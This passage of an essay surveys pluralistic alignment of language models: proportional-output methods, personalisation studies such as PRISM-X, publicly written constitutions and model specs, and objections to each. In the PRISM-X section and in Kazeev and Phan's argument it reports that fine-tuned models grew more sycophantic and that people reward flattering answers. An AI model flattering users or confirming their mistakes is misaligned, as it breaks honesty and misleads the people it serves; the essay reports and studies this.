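The developer must also choose which population to match. Wu and Bodhwani show that a good overall match can hide large errors for particular groups. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose an option. A model that swaps these figures still matches the overall figure of 50 percent.

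*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes several existing ways to build each form. A system can cover a range of views by generating several perspectives and combining them. Developers steer a model with prompts or reward models fitted to a user or group. They can match a population by generating varied answers and filtering them to fit survey results. Modular Pluralism, for example, covers a range of views by combining a general model with several models trained on different communities, and needs a further model to summarise the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give the whole range.

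### Output in proportion to the population

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with two responses that divide people almost evenly. RLHF without a penalty and Nash learning both always give the more popular response, so if 501 out of 1,000 people prefer one response, the output switches entirely to the other when two of those 501 change their minds.

With the usual penalty (*β* = 0.1) and a neutral starting model, the same two people would lower the first response's share only from 51 to 49 percent. But the penalty does not make the output proportional when the split is wider.

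Kim and colleagues want a method to satisfy four axioms, or formal requirements:

- **Monotonicity:** if people rank a response higher, its share of the output does not fall.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the method favours it.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** each response's share of the output is at least *α* times the share of people who rank it first. Exact proportionality means *α* = 1.
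- **Population-bounded manipulability:** there is a limit, which depends on a group's size, on how much output the group can win for its favourite by misreporting its other preferences.

Picking a person at random and giving their favourite response would satisfy all four. But pairwise comparisons do not always show how many people have each favourite. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. If instead half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, every comparison again splits evenly, but now A is nobody's favourite. A method that uses only the results of comparisons has to treat both populations the same way.

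Kim and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no such method can guarantee *α* above 2/*M* for every population, where *M* is the number of responses. With 20 responses, the guarantee can be at most a tenth of a proportional share. A developer could avoid this limit by asking people to pick a favourite from the full list.

Anyone who ranks a response first also prefers it in every comparison, so the share of people who rank it first can't be larger than *u*, its lowest level of support against any other response. Their own method uses this limit and gives each response a share of the output proportional to its *u*.

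On the car-free streets question, *u* is 50 percent for broad expansion, 50 percent for exemptions and 20 percent for current access. Dividing by their total of 120 gives output shares of about 42, 42 and 17 percent, compared with true first choices of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Exemptions get more than their share of first choices because many people rank them second, but current access, previously almost absent, now appears in the output. If the supporters of broad expansion falsely ranked current access above exemptions, they could raise their favourite's share to 50 percent, which is no more than their share of the population.

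Proportionality makes the output less popular on average. Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A randomly chosen person preferred RLHF's recommendation to a random film 78 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the proportional method. But RLHF never recommended some people's favourites, while the proportional method gave every film at least 49 percent of its proportional share. They prove that no method can guarantee proportional shares and also always choose the response that beats each alternative in a majority vote. Their method therefore has a setting that moves it gradually towards majority rule.

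The results for language models are weaker. When a small Qwen model learned simulated preferences among ten colours, the worst-treated colour got only 9 percent of its proportional share, compared with almost nothing under DPO. On general instructions, GPT-4.1 supplied the groups' preferences and classified the responses. For groups that differed over style, the worst-treated group's favourite received 50 percent of its proportional share, compared with 38 percent under DPO. For groups that differed in expertise, the figures were 14 and 13 percent. These experiments show that developers can apply the method to a language model, but not yet that it serves real minorities much better.

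### Fitting the model to each user

Even exactly proportional output often gives people a response they would not have chosen. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that models should learn what each user wants instead. It proposes "bounded personalization", which lets style, tone and level of detail vary freely, allows adaptation on value-laden topics only with safeguards, and keeps factual accuracy and safety rules the same for everyone.

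The paper argues that personalisation would benefit users with unusual tastes and make nobody else worse off. This is convincing when a model is adjusting the length of an explanation, but less so when it is giving political advice, because the answer one person gets can affect other people. The paper also cites gains of 15 to 30 percent on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised models.

People's own judgements give a more modest result. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited participants in the PRISM study back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked with four models without knowing which was which:

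- an ordinary Llama model;
- the same model after DPO on all PRISM participants' preferences together;
- a personalised version, which also learned a short set of numbers representing each participant's preferences;
- a model that received a written description of the participant in its prompt.

After seeing one response from each model, participants chose the personalised model 31.8 percent of the time, the pooled model 28.5 percent, the ordinary model 22.0 percent, and the one with a written description 17.7 percent. After longer conversations, they rated the personalised model 5.8 points above the ordinary one on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. Most of the gain came from training on a varied group of people, and fitting the model to the individual added about a point and a half.

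Some of the improvement came from longer answers. An extra 100 characters in a first response raised its odds of being chosen by 57 percent, and both fine-tuned models wrote more than the others. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the ordinary one, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. The written descriptions did badly largely because they led to shorter answers, so the experiment doesn't show that describing users in a prompt is a bad idea in general.

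Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants rewarded both traits. They had written their own prompts in the original study, so this fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy gets worse when people rate answers to their own prompts.

Researchers often test personalisation on simulated users, which PRISM-X suggests is risky. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's background and stated preferences. When the simulated users held their own conversations, their overall ranking of the four models matched that of the real participants. But they identified a particular person's favourite only 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This rose to 40 percent when they were given transcripts of the person's real conversations. By comparison, the participants' own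 ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite in 69 percent of cases. Simulated users can therefore help a developer choose one model for everybody, but they are a poor guide to the individual preferences that personalisation is meant to serve.

### Letting the public write the rules

Other proposals change who sets the target. In Constitutional AI, a developer writes a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to judge responses during training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help write one.

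The participants used Polis, an online deliberation tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, hateful statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, leaving 275 statements.

Polis then sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, which is the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest qualifying score was about 0.72, which a statement could reach with 85 percent agreement in both groups.

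Like other bridging methods, this one favours agreement between groups but doesn't protect a minority within either group. If everyone in one group and 90% of the other support a statement, it scores at least 0.9, even if the remaining 10% strongly oppose it. With only two groups, many minorities are too small to prevent a statement from scoring highly.

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own. The public version showed less social bias in tests covering nine characteristics, and did about as well on language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the public's principles, so it is uncertain how much the votes shaped its behaviour. The method still produces one target for everyone, chosen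 for broad agreement, unless the public votes for a principle requiring the model to present several views.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public views on specific model behaviour with the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

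The 80 percent figure is only a rough measure of support for the Spec. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the responses, and its ranking model, which had already been trained on human preferences, had to interpret vague rules. In an internal review, the company then adopted some proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It also looked for preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

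Participants in OpenAI's study judged responses alone, without weighing one principle against another. Polis at least exposes people to statements written by others, but they vote on those statements rather than discuss them. Citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to consider arguments, would allow more reflection but reach fewer people.

### The influence of whoever writes the principles

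A few people who write a model's principles can outweigh thousands of annotators, because each annotator influences the model one comparison at a time, while a written principle can affect every comparison it applies to. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is a way of combining people's preferences, and that someone still has to settle conflicts between its principles.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries. Developers can direct applications within those boundaries, and users can direct the model within the developers' limits. OpenAI also removed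 much of the detailed style guidance and added guidance on using conversations and memories to understand what a person wants.

The change may matter less in practice than the new structure suggests. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. But replacing detailed rules with broad values generally leaves more to interpretation. OpenAI's study gives the example of a rule that a model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which readers could apply in very different ways. If a model interprets the principles, the tendencies it learned from earlier data can affect the result. Some of the annotators' influence then passes to the people who write the principles, and some to the model that applies them.

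One clear advantage of written principles over a reward model is that people outside the company can read them and object, which is one of the purposes given in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. There is not yet much agreement on how to write them well. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance for developers.

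### Objections and replies

Presenting several views is misleading when one of them is true. Sorensen and colleagues allow for this by separating correct answers, which someone can conclusively verify, from reasonable ones. However, they count an answer as reasonable if the evidence is suggestive or if large parts of the population accept it. The second condition would let in a popular falsehood unless the developer excluded it separately. It would be better to check the evidence first and look for a range of views only where the evidence does not settle the question. The model's answer could also include how well supported each view is, though Sorensen and colleagues noted in 2024 that models struggled with this.

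Matching a population can also give harmful views a share of the output. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites a UNICEF estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A model that matched world opinion would say the same in about three answers out of ten. Sorensen and colleagues suggest removing unreasonable answers before matching the rest. That solves the problem, but people who hold the excluded view then have no influence on the model's answer to that question, and the developer has decided for the population.

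A model personalised using a user's ratings may keep confirming what that user already believes. The user then rates its next answers, which creates a separate feedback loop for each person. PRISM-X found more sycophancy after fine-tuning but did not follow users long enough to see whether their beliefs changed.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* replies that developers can require personalised models to show users opposing views, and that many people don't want to be in a filter bubble. It also argues that a shared model narrows opinion in another way, citing research in which nearly 70 percent more essays stayed neutral on a contested question when writers used language models extensively. Both risks are plausible, and limiting personalisation to style would avoid much of the filter-bubble risk but none of the narrowing caused by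 a shared model.

Public participation can replace one unrepresentative group with another. Anthropic's project reduced this risk by recruiting a sample matched to the population on age, gender, income and region, and by requiring participants to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. But it excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot tests without this filter had produced poor data. In a March 2023 survey, 42 percent of Americans had not heard of ChatGPT. OpenAI's participants had to read English. Random selection, payment and translation would help, but people who distrust AI companies may still refuse to take part.

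Kazeev and Phan object to the aim of matching recorded preferences. They argue that people want accurate and honest AI but, in the moment, reward answers that flatter them or confirm their mistakes. They conclude that a model should follow people's aspirations instead. Its objective should be competence, or solving the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within these limits, a model could adapt its language and customs to the user and present a range of views on real trade-offs, such as economic growth against conservation.

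For instance, Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting jobs through personal connections was common. A model that adapted fully to local practice might help users get jobs this way and make the practice harder to end. The floor would prevent the model from helping, even if most users wanted it to.

Critics can object that the floor reflects a particular culture, or that a small group has no right to impose it. Kazeev and Phan answer that each standard can be tested against something other than popular opinion. For example, a claim's accuracy can be checked against reality, however many people believe it. They also want developers to publish the floor and let affected communities challenge it.

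That works best for accuracy and honesty. The four standards may not exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want to exclude. They report that same-sex activity is a crime in 67 countries, and they don't want a model to endorse the views behind such laws. But accuracy, competence, honesty and the predictable application of rules don't establish that these laws are unjust. That judgment depends on a further value, such as equal treatment, which somebody also has to choose.

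### Comparison with reweighting

The two approaches address different parts of the problem:

| | Reweighting | Pluralistic alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One shared target, with corrected weights | A range of views, a chosen view or a population's mix of views |
| Data needed | Records of exposure, or each group's share of the data and of the population | The views people hold, how common they are, or what each user wants |
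| Minorities | Gain influence over the shared answer but may still get almost none of the output | Can keep a place in the output if the developer accepts their view |
| Feedback loops | Corrects earlier exposure, but training can amplify the leading view again | Can keep variety in later training data, but personalisation may create a loop for each user |
| Who decides | Whoever chooses the groups and weights | Whoever sets the acceptable range, the permitted perspectives or the reference population |

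Suppose a model's output becomes the next model's training text, and people's preferences split 60 to 40. Standard RLHF with *β* = 0.1 passes on a mix of about 98 to 2, while a distributional model passes on 60 to 40. But if the developer wrongly measured the split as 70 to 30, the distributional model passes on that error, much as early luck persists in Pólya's urn. If users republish only the answers they like best, their choices can amplify the majority's preference again, as in the model by Ferbach and colleagues.

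Combining correct weights with a distributional model can solve a problem that neither solves alone. In the earlier example, a group made up 30 percent of the population but supplied 10 percent of the labels, and everyone in it preferred a response that nobody else wanted. Under standard RLHF, correct weights raised that response to only 0.02 percent of the output. A distributional model would raise it to 10 percent without weights and 30 percent with them, matching the group's share of the population.

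Weights also matter for personalised models, because a new user has no history. The personalised model in PRISM-X uses a general profile learned from all participants for new users, so the make-up of that group determines what new users get. Both approaches also depend on varied candidate responses.

A developer could train a model toward one target for facts and safety, giving more weight to reliable experts, and train it to present a range of views where people's values differ. Many questions need both approaches. If asked about car-free streets, for example, a model should follow the evidence on whether they reduce pollution and present a range of views on how much inconvenience to drivers is acceptable, since that depends on what residents value.
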